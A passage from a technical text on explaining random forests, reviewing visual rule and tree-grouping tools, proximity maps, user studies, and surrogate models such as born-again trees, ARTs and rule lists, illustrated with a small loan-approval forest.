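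Li and colleagues argue that the rare rules are often the ones that expose a flaw. Their tool, RuleExplorer, starts with at most 80 rules, which an optimisation program picks to reproduce the forest's predictions as well as possible, with a bonus for unusual rules. To find the unusual ones, they fit a simple classifier that predicts a rule's class from its conditions. A rule gets a high anomaly score when the classifier assigns its class a low probability. Users can select any rows and zoom in to see hidden rules with similar conditions.

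The idea extends earlier work such as *RuleMatrix* (2018), which also puts rules in rows and features in columns. RuleMatrix adds views of how records flow through the rules and how closely the rules agree with the original model.

Li and colleagues measured this agreement for random forests on six data sets. The 80 selected rules gave the same class as the forest for between 84% and 97% of the test records, better than three rival methods with the same number of rules. On the credit card data, 80 rules selected from 7,085 agreed with the forest 95% of the time. Users can still reach every rule in RuleExplorer, but those who stop at the opening screen see a model that differs from the forest on up to 16% of test records. The opening screen also can't show every rule behind a single prediction, because each applicant satisfies 200 rules in a 200-tree forest.

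A bank account manager and a data scientist tried the tool on that credit card forest. They found a common rule whose leaf contained unemployed applicants with past defaults and no income, all labelled as approved. After the manager changed those labels and the data scientist retrained the forest, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.2%. They then examined the 20 rules with the highest anomaly scores. The top rule covered a single applicant, who was 18 and supposedly had ten years of work experience. They traced two of the 20 rules to wrong labels and 16 to accidental associations, such as approval for people with a driving licence. With corrected labels and additional training data, accuracy reached 88.6%.

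The tool clearly helped them find bad records, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. About two thirds of the 500 test cases were synthetic, and the manager who corrected the training labels had also helped to label those cases. Part of the gain in accuracy may only show that the forest's predictions moved closer to the manager's judgements.

VisRuler, a tool by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, stacks the features vertically. It draws each selected rule as a set of bars and each training record as a line running down through the features, with a black line for the record to be explained. For the applicant, the user could select the three rules that apply and ask for their overlap, which is the narrow box from the earlier discussion of decision paths. None of the nine loans falls inside it, so the user would see that no past borrower followed the same path as the applicant in all three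 trees.

VisRuler avoids some of the difficulty by training small models: random forests and AdaBoost models (an early kind of boosted trees) with 2 to 20 trees each. Even so, one 18-tree forest had 1,483 paths on German credit data. In a made-up scenario with a bank manager and an analyst, the analyst chooses a forest of 7 trees and 589 paths because it is simpler. They then hide 1,928 rules that cover few customers, the kind RuleExplorer tries to keep in view.

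Later in the scenario, the manager compares two contradictory rules for a new customer. Of the similar past customers, eight were rejected and 12 were accepted. The forests vote to accept the new customer, the boosted models vote to reject, and the manager rejects. The display shows the disagreement but gives the manager no way to decide which models to believe.

### Maps of records

Another option is to draw the records instead of the rules. The usual method starts from proximity, the share of trees in which two records land in the same leaf, and treats 1 minus the proximity as the distance between them. *Multidimensional scaling* then places the records on a flat page so that their distances on the page match these as closely as possible. Mazumdar and colleagues trace the idea to Breiman and use it for one view in their tool, RFMap.

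In the loan forest, records 1, 2 and 4 share a leaf in every tree, so they fall on one point, and records 7, 8 and 9 fall on another for the same reason. These two points are 1 apart. The applicant is 1/3 from the unpaid group, record 5 is 1/3 from the applicant, and the repaid group is 1/3 from record 5. These distances fit only if the four points lie on a straight line, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The map would therefore show the applicant closer to the borrowers who did not repay than to those who did.

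Record 6 doesn't fit on this map, and adding dimensions doesn't help. Its distances of 2/3 from record 5 and 1 from the repaid group force it onto the same spot as records 1, 2 and 4, but it should be 1/3 from them because tree 1 puts it in a leaf of its own. Using the square roots of the distances makes an exact placement possible, but the six distinct points then need five dimensions. A flat map of even this small forest has to misplace some records, and a reader can't tell from the dots which ones or by how much.

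The choice of proximity matters as much as the choice of projection. The original definition exaggerates the separation between classes, so the map above puts record 5 next to the repaid loans. On a map drawn from RF-GAP, the version that Rhodes and colleagues proposed, record 5 would sit among the unpaid loans, and a user would notice that the forest misclassifies this borrower when it uses only trees that weren't trained on that record. Two neat clusters on a proximity map are therefore poor evidence that the forest separates the classes well.

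Some users draw proximities with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to preserve each point's nearest neighbours rather than all the distances. These methods often give clearer clusters than multidimensional scaling, but the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them mean little. In any of these maps, the applicant's position shows which borrowers the forest treats as similar, but not whether income or debt made them similar.

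### Maps of rules

Maps can also show rules, with one dot for each, and RFMap draws such a map alongside its map of records. When a user selects a record, the tool highlights the rules that apply to it and keeps the others in view, which answers the objection to iForest. For the applicant, it would highlight three of the eight dots. Rule 1b would probably lie near 2c, which also predicts repayment for higher incomes and lower debts, and the other two highlighted rules would probably lie among those that predict no repayment. A user could also compare forests, for example to see how removing the depth limit changes the rules. Mazumdar and colleagues say that the method handles thousands of trees and illustrate it with two usage scenarios.

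VisRuler has a similar map. It describes each rule by the lowest and highest value it allows for every feature, so a rule over nine features becomes a list of 18 numbers. UMAP uses these lists to place each rule as a dot on the map. The dot's size shows how many training records the rule covers, its opacity shows how pure the rule is, and its colours show the predicted class and the kind of model.

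When Chatzimparmpas and colleagues used this display on data about happiness in 156 countries, one cluster looked like a single group of pure rules until they zoomed in and found several very impure ones among the overlapping dots. The layout depends on how many neighbours UMAP is set to consider. VisRuler used 20 for the happiness data and 100, its maximum, for the credit data. A cluster on such a map is a good place to start, but the user needs to open it and read the rules before drawing any conclusion.

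### Groups of similar trees

At the IEEE VIS conference in November 2025, Sondag and colleagues presented a tool that sorts similar trees into groups and draws each group. This gives more detail than a single summary of the forest without showing every tree. The result depends on how the tool measures the distance between two trees.

The measure starts with a single feature. Each rule allows an interval of values for every feature, and a feature that the rule doesn't test keeps its full range. For the intervals $I_1$ and $I_2$ of two rules, the distance is

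$$d_f = 1 - \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{\max(|I_1|, |I_2|)}$$

The distance $d_f$ is 0 when the intervals are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance between two rules, $d_R$, is the average of $d_f$ over all features.

Rules 1b and 2c predict repayment in trees 1 and 2, where incomes range from 15 to 80 and debts from 20 to 70. Rule 1b covers incomes from 32.5 to 80 and rule 2c covers 30 to 80. The overlap is 47.5 and the longer interval is 50, so the income distance is 1 − 47.5/50 = 0.05. For debt, the intervals are 20 to 55 and 20 to 45, so the distance is 1 − 25/35 = 0.286. The average of the two distances is 0.168.

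To get from tree $T_1$ to tree $T_2$, the method matches each rule in $T_1$ with the closest rule in $T_2$ that predicts the same class, and averages the distances:

$$d(T_1, T_2) = \frac{1}{|R(T_1)|}\sum_{r \in R(T_1)}\ \min_{r' \in R(T_2)} d_R(r, r')$$

Here $R(T)$ is the set of rules in a tree, and a rule's distance is 1 if the other tree has no rule for the same class. From tree 1 to tree 2, rule 1a matches 2b at a distance of 0.321, 1b matches 2c at 0.168 and 1c matches 2a at 0.335, so the tree distance is their mean, 0.275.

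| From | To tree 1 | To tree 2 | To tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| Tree 2 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.496 |
| Tree 3 | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0 |

The distance between two trees can depend on the direction of comparison. When the rules in tree 1 are matched to rules in tree 3, rule 1c gets a poor match, but in the other direction no rule in tree 3 is matched to 1c.

Sondag and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores the order of the splits, so trees with the same rules are at distance 0. Trees that make the same predictions through different rules have a distance above 0. For example, if tree 1 tested debt before income with the same thresholds, its predictions would stay the same, but its distance from the original would be 0.095. Averaging over features also shrinks real differences when there are many features. With 100 features, two rules that test only income and cover separate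 income ranges are just 0.01 apart.

The tool then clusters the trees by *complete linkage*, which measures the distance between two groups by their two most distant members and so favours compact groups. The user can change the number of groups with a slider. Each group's *representative tree* is the one with the smallest distance to the others in the group.

Sondag and colleagues also tried measures based on the trees' predictions, split points and structure, but found that these gave weaker clusters or were sensitive to outliers. Choosing a measure because it produces clear clusters makes a tool more likely to show groups in a forest that has no natural ones.

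### What a representative tree leaves out

In the loan forest, trees 1 and 2 are the closest pair and would be grouped first, yet they make opposite predictions for the applicant. If all three trees formed one group, tree 1 would represent it, since it has the smallest total distance in either direction. Tree 1 is the only tree that predicts repayment for the applicant, so its prediction would lead to approval of a loan that the forest refuses.

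Because a single representative tree loses information, Sondag and colleagues' *Rule Plot* draws all the rules in the group and uses the representative only to arrange them. The plot assigns each rule to the representative's closest rule that predicts the same class. Each of the representative's rules becomes a column with one strip per feature, and the strip is darker at values that more of the assigned rules allow. A bar under each column shows how many test records its rules classified correctly and incorrectly.

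With tree 1 as the representative, the column for repayment would collect rules 1b, 2c and 3b. Rules 1b and 2c allow the applicant's income of 45, and rules 1b and 3b allow the debt of 50, so only 1b of these three applies. The strips show each feature separately, so they can't show which conditions hold together. A user who sees that two rules allow each value might conclude that two rules apply. To check, the user has to filter the plot by the applicant's values or open the individual trees.

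A second display, the *Feature Plot*, ignores thresholds and shows which features the trees use at each level. Each row is a level, divided among the features in proportion to the number of splits on them. For the whole loan forest, the top row would be two thirds income and one third debt, and the second row would be half income and half debt. Maçãs and colleagues draw a similar grid for an entire forest, with a row for each feature and a column for each level. Each cell shows how the classes are distributed. They used it on 500 trees, each five levels deep, that predict whether a phone company should contact a customer by e-mail, text message or phone call. In the lower levels, the class mixes looked much alike for every feature, because each split there depends on several earlier ones.

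Sondag and colleagues demonstrated their tool on a dataset of glass fragments with nine features and six classes. The forest was 84% accurate, but it classified a quarter of the "Building" fragments as "Building float". When they filtered the Rule Plot to these two classes, the rules that led to errors had nearly the same ranges as those that led to correct answers. Many of these rules split calcium at about 8.3. This suggests either that the two types overlap or that the data lack a feature that would tell them apart, and a glass expert would have to decide which.

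The Feature Plots showed that barium was always the first split in two groups of trees. In a third group, the first splits were spread over several features, and the rules were more complicated. Sondag and colleagues interpret this as different ways of reaching a classification. It may also result from the random draw of features at each node. If the forest used the common setting of three features out of nine, barium was available at the root of only about a third of the trees, so trees that start with another feature may not have had barium as an option.

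They also looked at a single fragment by filtering on its feature values. Most trees classified it with similar rules that allowed only narrow ranges of sodium, barium and iron. The researchers took this as a sign that its classification was sensitive to small changes. A small change would move the fragment to other rules, but those rules might predict the same class. Sondag and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a record's rules across several groups is hard, and that the tool lacks a proper view for tracing one record. For the applicant, a table with one row per tree would be better. The groups are more useful for someone who wants to know how a forest works in general or where it goes wrong.

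The tool works well with many trees but less well with many features or classes, because it identifies both by colour.

### What the user studies measured

The iForest study was qualitative and had ten participants. The other studies vary in what they recorded, and most tested one tool without comparing it with another.

| Tool | Participants | What the study recorded | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
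| ExMatrix | 13 people with a background in machine learning | answers to four questions | none |
| VisRuler | 12 researchers | answers to five questions, times, ratings | none |
| RuleExplorer | 6 experts | interviews | none |
| Sondag and colleagues' tool | 2 experts | work on six tasks, ratings | none |
| Maçãs and colleagues' tool | 11 academics and doctoral students | answers to questions | alternative charts |

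In the ExMatrix user study, 13 participants worked with a forest trained on breast-cancer data, with the feature names replaced by numbers so that medical knowledge could not help. Ten correctly matched ranges of values to classes in the overview, and ten found the feature most associated with one class in the table for a single prediction. They did worse with the view of smallest changes. Eight identified the changes that would support the prediction, and only six identified the changes that might reverse it, which a refused borrower would care about most. With 13 people the scores are imprecise, so ten correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

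VisRuler's participants watched an 18-minute video and practised for five minutes before answering five multiple-choice questions about the happiness data. They got 53 of 60 answers right, compared with about 15 expected from guessing. The two slowest questions, about which features determined a class or a single country's classification, took about six minutes each, but only one of the 24 answers was wrong. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues marked the answers against their own analysis. Three people chose a different model from the one in that analysis, which also changed the number of disputed countries they found, so each was marked wrong twice for one defensible choice.

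All 12 participants regularly worked with machine learning, although four had never used an ensemble method. VisRuler is meant for a machine-learning expert and a domain expert working together, but the study tested people individually and included nobody in the role of a bank manager. The study therefore shows that trained researchers can read the display, but it does not show that the display helps lenders make better decisions.

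The six people interviewed about RuleExplorer liked it, found it easy to learn and said it increased their trust in the model. However, all six were among the eight experts who helped set its design goals, and three had taken part in the case studies. Greater trust is not necessarily a benefit either, since a good explanation of a bad forest should reduce trust. Li and colleagues left a comparison with other tools to future work.

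Sondag and colleagues recruited two experts who had not worked on the tool. Both did well on the first three tasks, which included finding the most important features and the class with the most errors. When asked how the forest recognises one class and why it misclassifies another, they found several factors but were unsure whether they had enough information. One couldn't judge how well the groups represented the forest. Even with the summaries, both relied heavily on the ordinary drawings of individual trees to check their findings.

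The two experts scored the tool 70 and 82.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire with an average score of 68. On ICE-T, which asks how valuable people find a visualisation, they gave it 6.02 and 5.65 out of 7. VisRuler averaged 6.24 on ICE-T, but with different participants, data and tasks, so the scores don't show which tool is better. Both questionnaires measure opinion, and one expert gave high ratings after failing to answer a question about the groups.

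Maçãs and colleagues compared designs, but only within their own tool. Participants found it easier to read the share of each class from stacked bars than from a chart that marked every threshold, but they still considered the thresholds important. For pairs of features, a grid of coloured cells led to more correct answers than a grid of pie charts, although the questions differed slightly. Six of the 11 participants were designers, so the results are better evidence of how well people read the charts than of how well they understand forests.

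A stronger test would give one group a visual tool and another group something simpler, such as SHAP values or the three training records with the most weight in the prediction. Both groups would predict the forest's answers for new borrowers and look for errors planted in the training data. Sondag and colleagues say that an in-depth comparison is needed and that existing results can't provide one, because each system has been tested on different tasks and data.

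## Replacing a forest with one tree or a short list of rules

Visual tools keep the forest and help a person look at it. Another option is to build a smaller model that imitates the forest, and to read that instead. Researchers call the smaller model a *surrogate*. It can be a single tree, a list of rules or a linear formula, and there are four separate things it can be good at:

- *Fidelity* is how closely its predictions agree with the forest's.
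- *Structural similarity* is how closely the variables it uses match those the forest uses.
- *Compactness* is how little there is to read, counted in splits, conditions or coefficients.
- *Accuracy* is how well it predicts the true outcome.

A single split on income at 52.5, the most compact tree possible, could serve as a surrogate for the loan forest. It matches the forest's vote on eight of the nine loans, missing only record 5. The forest classifies all nine correctly, so the split is also correct on those eight. But it leaves out debt, which two of the three trees use. Lowering the applicant's debt from 50 to 40 would change the forest's vote to yes, which nobody could learn from the surrogate.

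### A tree fitted to the forest's predictions

The simplest way to replace a forest with one tree is to have the forest predict the outcome for a set of records, then train an ordinary decision tree on those predictions instead of the true labels. This is known as *oracle coaching*, with the forest as the oracle.

The choice of records matters. In the loan example, the forest's votes on the nine training loans are identical to the true labels, so a tree fitted to those votes would be the same as one fitted to the labels and would reveal nothing about the forest. Any forest that fits its training data closely has this problem. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang, who proposed "born again" trees in 1996, used the ensemble to create a new data set and grew the tree on that. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), one of several later works in this line, quotes the original problem as finding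 the tree that best represents the ensemble for a given probability distribution over the inputs, which means that a different distribution can give a different tree.

Fitting the forest's averages instead of its votes also helps. Record 5 has an average of 2/3, records 7, 8 and 9 have 1, and the others have 0. Splitting on income at 52.5 leaves the smallest squared error, 0.370, compared with 0.756 for the next best split. The one-split surrogate uses the 52.5 split and predicts 1/9 for the applicant, while the forest predicts 1/3.

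Several methods change what the leaves contain or how the algorithm picks its splits. SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models) puts a small formula in each leaf, which adds up a separate effect for each feature. For every candidate split, it fits one formula to each side and keeps the split with the smallest total error. One such formula may capture a smooth trend that would take an ordinary tree many steps. GUIDE also has formulas in its leaves but chooses the feature before the threshold. It checks which records the current formula predicts too high or too low, then tests which feature best explains the pattern. CTree and MOB keep constant leaves and stop splitting when a statistical test finds no feature still related to the forest's predictions.

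### A tree chosen from the forest, or assembled from its parts

None of those methods looks inside the forest. Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012), in *Identifying representative trees from ensembles*, instead pick one of the forest's own trees, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This is the *most representative tree*. They offer three main distances between two trees:

- the share of variables that one tree uses and the other does not
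- the share of pairs of records that one tree puts in the same leaf and the other separates
- the average squared difference between the two trees' predictions

On the nine loans, trees 1 and 2 tie under all three distances. Both use income and debt and predict every label correctly, and tree 3 is equally far from each. But tree 1 approves the applicant, and tree 2 rejects them.

A later distance, *weighted splitting variables*, also takes account of how high in the tree a variable appears. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, define a usage score for variable v in tree i and sum the squared differences:

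$$U_i(v) = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k \text{ splits on } v} \frac{1}{2^{\,l(k)-1}}, \qquad d(T_i, T_j) = \sum_v \bigl(U_i(v) - U_j(v)\bigr)^2$$

Here $l(k)$ is the level of split k, with the root at level 1, and $L_i$ is the deepest level with a split. Tree 1 scores 0.5 for income and 0.25 for debt, tree 2 scores 0.25 and 0.5, and tree 3 scores 1 and 0. Their average distances to the other trees are 0.219, 0.469 and 0.563, so tree 1 is the representative. As with the grouped trees in the previous section, the representative approves a loan that the forest refuses.

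Kronziel points out in *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* that the few randomly chosen variables a tree can split on at a node may all be useless for prediction. The tree then splits on noise, possibly at the root, and a reader who sees that variable at the top will think it important.

The *artificial representative tree*, or ART, is meant to avoid this. Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures*. The algorithm collects the splits in the forest, usually only those on variables that pass a test of importance. It builds every possible one-split tree from them and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to the trees in the forest. It then adds one split at a time, trying every possible addition and keeping the closest tree, until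 another split brings the tree no closer.

For the loan forest, a split on income has an average distance of 0.375 and a split on debt has one of 1.04, so income goes at the root. Adding a split on debt below it lowers the distance to 0.146. Every possible third split raises the distance to at least 0.167, so the ART has two splits.

This distance uses the variables and their positions but not the thresholds, which have to be chosen separately. Suppose the labels give an income threshold of 32.5 at the root. The forest contains debt thresholds of 45 and 55, and both separate record 6 perfectly from the repaid loans. With 55, the ART is a copy of tree 1 and approves the applicant. With 45, it refuses the applicant, as the forest does, but no tree in the forest combines the conditions in its upper branch ("income above 32.5 and debt at most 45").

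In Kronziel's simulations, ARTs' predictions were closer to the forest's than those of most representative trees, and ARTs used almost no noise variables. In the few simple scenarios that also included trees fitted to the forest's predictions, the fitted trees matched those predictions better than ARTs did but used more noise variables.

### Short lists of rules

Each path in a forest is already a rule, so a surrogate can also be a selection of these rules. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) describes *inTrees* (interpretable trees), a method that works on random forests and boosted trees. The method extracts the rules and scores each by its error on the true labels, the share of records it covers and its length. It then removes unnecessary conditions, such as the income condition in tree 1's rule for record 6. The shortened rule, "debt above 55, so not repaid", also covers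 record 4.

Finally, inTrees puts the rules in order. It takes the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties first by wider coverage and then by fewer conditions. It sets aside the records that rule covers, rescores the other rules on the rest, and repeats. A new record gets the prediction of the first rule that fits it, or a default if none does. For the loans, two equally good starting rules are "income at most 32.5, so not repaid" and "debt above 45, so not repaid". The resulting list can reproduce either tree 1 or tree 2, depending on how the program breaks the remaining ties.

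Three other methods, as researchers now use them to explain forests, grow a new set of trees on the original forest's predictions and choose rules from those trees instead of from the forest.

*SIRUS* (stable and interpretable rule set) restricts the new trees' thresholds to a few quantiles of each feature, so the same rule appears in many trees. It keeps the rules that occur most often. Each rule returns one number for records that meet its conditions and another for those that don't, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. For example, the rule "income above 32.5" would return 0.733 for borrowers who meet it and 0 for the rest, which are the mean forest averages of the two groups.

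*Node harvest*, which Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2010, gives each node of the new trees a non-negative weight. It chooses the weights to minimise squared error, while requiring the weights of the nodes that contain any given training record to add up to 1. Most weights are zero. Suppose the method keeps the group of all nine loans, with weight 0.2, and two income groups, up to 52.5 and above 52.5, with weight 0.8 each. The applicant is in the group of all loans, whose mean forest average is 0.407, and the lower-income group, whose mean is 0.111. The prediction is 0.2 × 0.407 + 0.8 × 0.111 = 0.17.

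*RuleFit*, by Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu, turns every rule into a yes/no variable and fits a linear model to these variables and the original features. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to exactly zero. Unlike the other two methods, RuleFit can give a rule a negative weight.

### What an exact copy costs

All these surrogates can predict a different class from the forest for some records. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to build the smallest tree that gives the same class as the forest's vote for every possible record, including records no real person could have.

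The method relies on the fact that the forest's thresholds cut the feature space into cells, and the vote cannot change inside a cell. The loan forest has three income thresholds and two debt thresholds, which make 4 × 3 = 12 cells. A region is any rectangular block of cells, and there are 60 of them here. The smallest possible depth Φ of a tree for region R is

$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have the same vote} \\ \min_{\text{cuts}} \bigl\{1 + \max(\Phi(R_{left}),\, \Phi(R_{right}))\bigr\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

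The algorithm solves each region at most once, stores the result, and uses bounds to skip most regions. It needs to skip them because ten features with ten thresholds each would give about 10^18 regions.

The exact tree for the loan forest first tests whether debt is at most 45. If so, it predicts repayment for incomes above 32.5. If not, it predicts repayment only for debts up to 55 and incomes above 52.5. The tree has four splits and five leaves, while the forest's three trees have eight leaves in total. It doesn't use the forest's income threshold of 30 because that threshold never changes the majority. A tree that also reproduced the forest's averages would need nine leaves.

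Vidal and colleagues tried the method on six data sets, each with a forest of ten trees at most three levels deep. The table shows the average number of leaves.

| Data | Forest, all trees | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
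| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

The exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest it copied on three of the data sets, but on the other three it had between three and fifteen times as many leaves, too many for anyone to read as a whole. A single path is easier to follow. The least-depth trees were 9.3 levels deep on average, so explaining one prediction took at most about nine tests, while running a record through ten three-level trees can take thirty.

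Much of the single tree's size comes from regions that contain no training records, where the votes of the forest's trees combine in arbitrary ways. Pruning removes any split that has no training records on one side. This reduced the average size to 32.8 leaves and barely changed accuracy (0.803, against 0.804 for the forest), but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. In the loan tree, no past borrower had a debt between 45 and 55 and an income above 52.5, so pruning removes that branch. The pruned tree refuses a borrower with an income of 60 and a debt of 50, whom the forest accepts. Vidal and colleagues compared accuracy before and after pruning, which can stay the same even when individual predictions change.

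Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree is exact. Minimising the number of leaves took 234 seconds on average and about 23 minutes on the breast-cancer data. A faster version still produces an exact tree, but not necessarily the smallest. It took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees had about 20% more leaves. All these forests were tiny, and the running time grew exponentially with the number of features, so the method is not practical for forests of hundreds of deep trees.

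### Twelve methods compared

Until recently, comparisons of surrogates covered two to four methods on a few data sets. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve methods on 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets, with an ordinary decision tree as a reference.

| Method | What it learns from | What the user reads | Tested on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
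| Linear model | forest's predictions | one formula | no |
| OC-CART | forest's predictions | a tree | yes |
| CTree | forest's predictions | a tree | yes |
| MOB | forest's predictions | a tree | no |
| SLIM | forest's predictions | a tree with formulas in its leaves | no |
| GUIDE | forest's predictions | a tree with formulas in its leaves | no |
| Most representative tree | forest's trees | one of those trees | yes |
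| ART | forest's splits and true labels | a new tree | yes |
| inTrees | forest's rules and true labels | an ordered list of rules | yes |
| SIRUS | forest's predictions | weighted rules | no |
| Node harvest | forest's predictions | weighted, overlapping groups | no |
| RuleFit | forest's predictions | weighted rules and features | yes |

OC-CART applies the ordinary tree algorithm, CART, to the forest's predictions. Each forest had 500 trees. To keep the surrogates similar in size, most had to have at least 10% of the training records in every leaf, which allows at most ten leaves. The rule methods had different limits, and the most representative tree had none because it is taken unpruned from the forest.

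No method won on every measure. These are the leaders on the real data:

| Aim | Regression (28 data sets) | Classification (39 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART |
| Use the same variables as the forest | most representative tree, then SIRUS | most representative tree, then inTrees |
| Be compact | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees, then RuleFit |

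SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. The linear model was among the best three on 14 but beat SLIM on only three. When the two match the forest about equally well, Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model, since one set of coefficients is easier to explain than SLIM's different set in each leaf.

For classification, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, although it never uses the forest's predictions as a target. The comparison included only five other surrogates because the software for the remaining six handled only regression. In regression, inTrees and RuleFit were the worst at predicting the outcome. Mairhöfer and colleagues used a simpler procedure than the original to choose inTrees' regression rules, which may partly explain its poor result.

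In the simulations, ART needed three or four decisions (splits, rule conditions or coefficients) for regression and two to five for classification. The most representative tree needed 25 to 76 for classification and reached 671 in one regression setting, which is too many to read. In that setting, the tree split on all 100 variables, although only eight affected the outcome.

In the simulations, a model could also predict much like the forest while using different variables. In one setting, the outcome depended on two of 20 yes/no variables through an "exclusive or" rule, which a method can capture only by using the two together. RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions there, but its choice of variables matched the forest's poorly. ART's predictions were nearly as close, and it used both relevant variables and no irrelevant ones. In the regression settings with simple linear effects,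 the linear model also reproduced the forest's predictions well using a rather different set of variables.

The structural similarity measure compares which variables two models use but ignores their thresholds, so in a setting with only two variables, ten methods got a perfect score just by using both.

A bigger flaw is that the compactness measure counts the splits in a tree but not the coefficients in its leaves. A SLIM tree with two splits has three leaves, and with 20 features it could contain 60 coefficients, but its complexity would be two. GUIDE often made no split and scored zero, even though it had fitted a linear formula to the whole data set. SLIM's higher fidelity is therefore partly due to coefficients that its complexity score leaves out.

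Many runs also failed. Node harvest gave results for only 13 of the 28 regression data sets and failed with numerical errors on the rest. ART exceeded the 24-hour limit in every run on two large data sets and in most runs on a third, and RuleFit exceeded it on two. SLIM had errors in some runs on four small data sets. The averages for different methods therefore cover different data sets. Three of the programs (inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest) are no longer on CRAN, the main library of R packages, because their maintainers left problems unresolved, so users have to install archived versions.

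Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly report ranks, which show the order of the methods but not the size of the gaps between them. They also left most settings at recommended or default values, and tuning could change the order. The team includes inventors of ART, but the results are not especially favourable to it. Although compact, ART was among the methods furthest from the forest's predictions in the regression simulations.

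### Ten rules, ranges and small groups of trees

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows how much accuracy a very short list of rules can keep. Earlier methods such as RuleFit keep or drop whole rules, so rules from deep trees stay long. The paper's method can also cut a rule short at any node on its path. A solver picks at most K rules and a weight for each to minimise the squared error on the true outcomes plus a small penalty on large weights. If it picks a rule that ends at one node, it cannot also pick a rule that ends below that node.

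They tested it on boosted trees for 25 regression data sets. With ten rules, R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains) was typically about 10% lower than for the full ensemble. Its advantage over FIRE, the best competing method, grew with tree depth, from about 8% at depth three to 50% at depth seven. This makes sense because a seven-condition rule covers few records, so ten such rules leave out most of the data.

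Their main example predicts how long patients stay in intensive care, using 21,023 admissions and 217 features. An ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees had an R² of 0.32, compared with 0.31 for ten extracted rules and 0.21 for a single decision tree. The rules form a scorecard that adjusts the average stay. It subtracts 0.85 days if a patient has at most seven distinct diagnosis codes and another 1.82 days if a pressure reading on the ventilator is low. If only these two rules apply, the prediction is the average stay minus 2.67 days. On a survey of US household income, the ensemble had an R² of 0.55 and ten rules had 0.50.

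The scorecard's weights come from the true outcomes, and the scores measure accuracy, not fidelity to the ensemble. Two models with an R² of about 0.3 can give different predictions for many patients. The scorecard is therefore a strong alternative to the ensemble, but the results do not show that it explains the ensemble's predictions.

*Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) uses an ART as the predictor itself and gives a range around each prediction. The method runs held-back calibration records through the finished tree. In each leaf, it adds each record's error (the true value minus the leaf's prediction) to the leaf's prediction. The middle 95% of the resulting values gives the range, and the share above a threshold gives the chance of exceeding it. For example, one tree can predict a patient's blood-sugar marker and the chance that it passes the level for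 diabetes. Each leaf needs at least 39 calibration records for a 95% range with two finite ends.

The researchers compared ARTs with ordinary decision trees of similar size on 21 data sets and on health data from 3,683 Americans. On the health data, the ARTs used almost the same variables each time they were refitted on a different part of the data, while the decision trees' variables changed much more. The decision trees predicted slightly better and gave narrower ranges. Stable variables did not guarantee stable predictions, and on some of the 21 data sets the ARTs' predictions changed more between refits than the decision trees' did.

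A single tree may not represent a varied forest well, so Kronziel and colleagues sorted the forest's trees into up to ten clusters, built one ART for each cluster and averaged the ARTs' predictions. They compared these small groups of ARTs with the most representative tree from each cluster, the most representative trees overall, and trees drawn at random from the forest. The forests again had 500 trees, and the tests used two simulations and 19 real data sets.

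In the simulations, the ARTs matched the forest more closely than the representative trees did, especially in small groups of trees. On most real data sets, the representative trees were closer to the forest and more accurate, though they had more leaves. Larger groups did better with every method, and in them randomly drawn trees did nearly as well as the representative ones. Much of the gain therefore comes from averaging several trees.

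To test whether the clusters mattered, Kronziel and colleagues also built ARTs from randomly assigned clusters. The actual clusters produced ARTs closer to the forest in the simulations and often on the real data, but they improved accuracy less consistently. Building the ARTs took a median of about 12 minutes per data set, compared with about 0.01 minutes for picking representative trees, and some runs on five of the 19 data sets exceeded the 15-hour limit. Readers also have to study ten trees instead of one, and the researchers did not test whether people understood a group of trees better than a single tree.

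### What a user can conclude about the forest

A surrogate with high fidelity on new records is likely to match the forest on other records of the same kind. If it agrees with the forest on all 300 randomly chosen new applicants, the true rate of disagreement among such applicants is very likely below 1%, but the rate could be far higher for a group that hardly appears in the sample. Fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline, because a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees 90% of the time with a forest that refuses 90% of applicants.

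A forest can use a variable that its surrogate leaves out. The one-split loan surrogate omits debt, for example, though debt can decide the applicant's case. A compact surrogate drops variables that add little to its overall score, such as one that changes the outcome for one applicant in fifty. An auditor who wants to know whether a forest uses age or postcode should therefore change that variable in the records and run the forest again.

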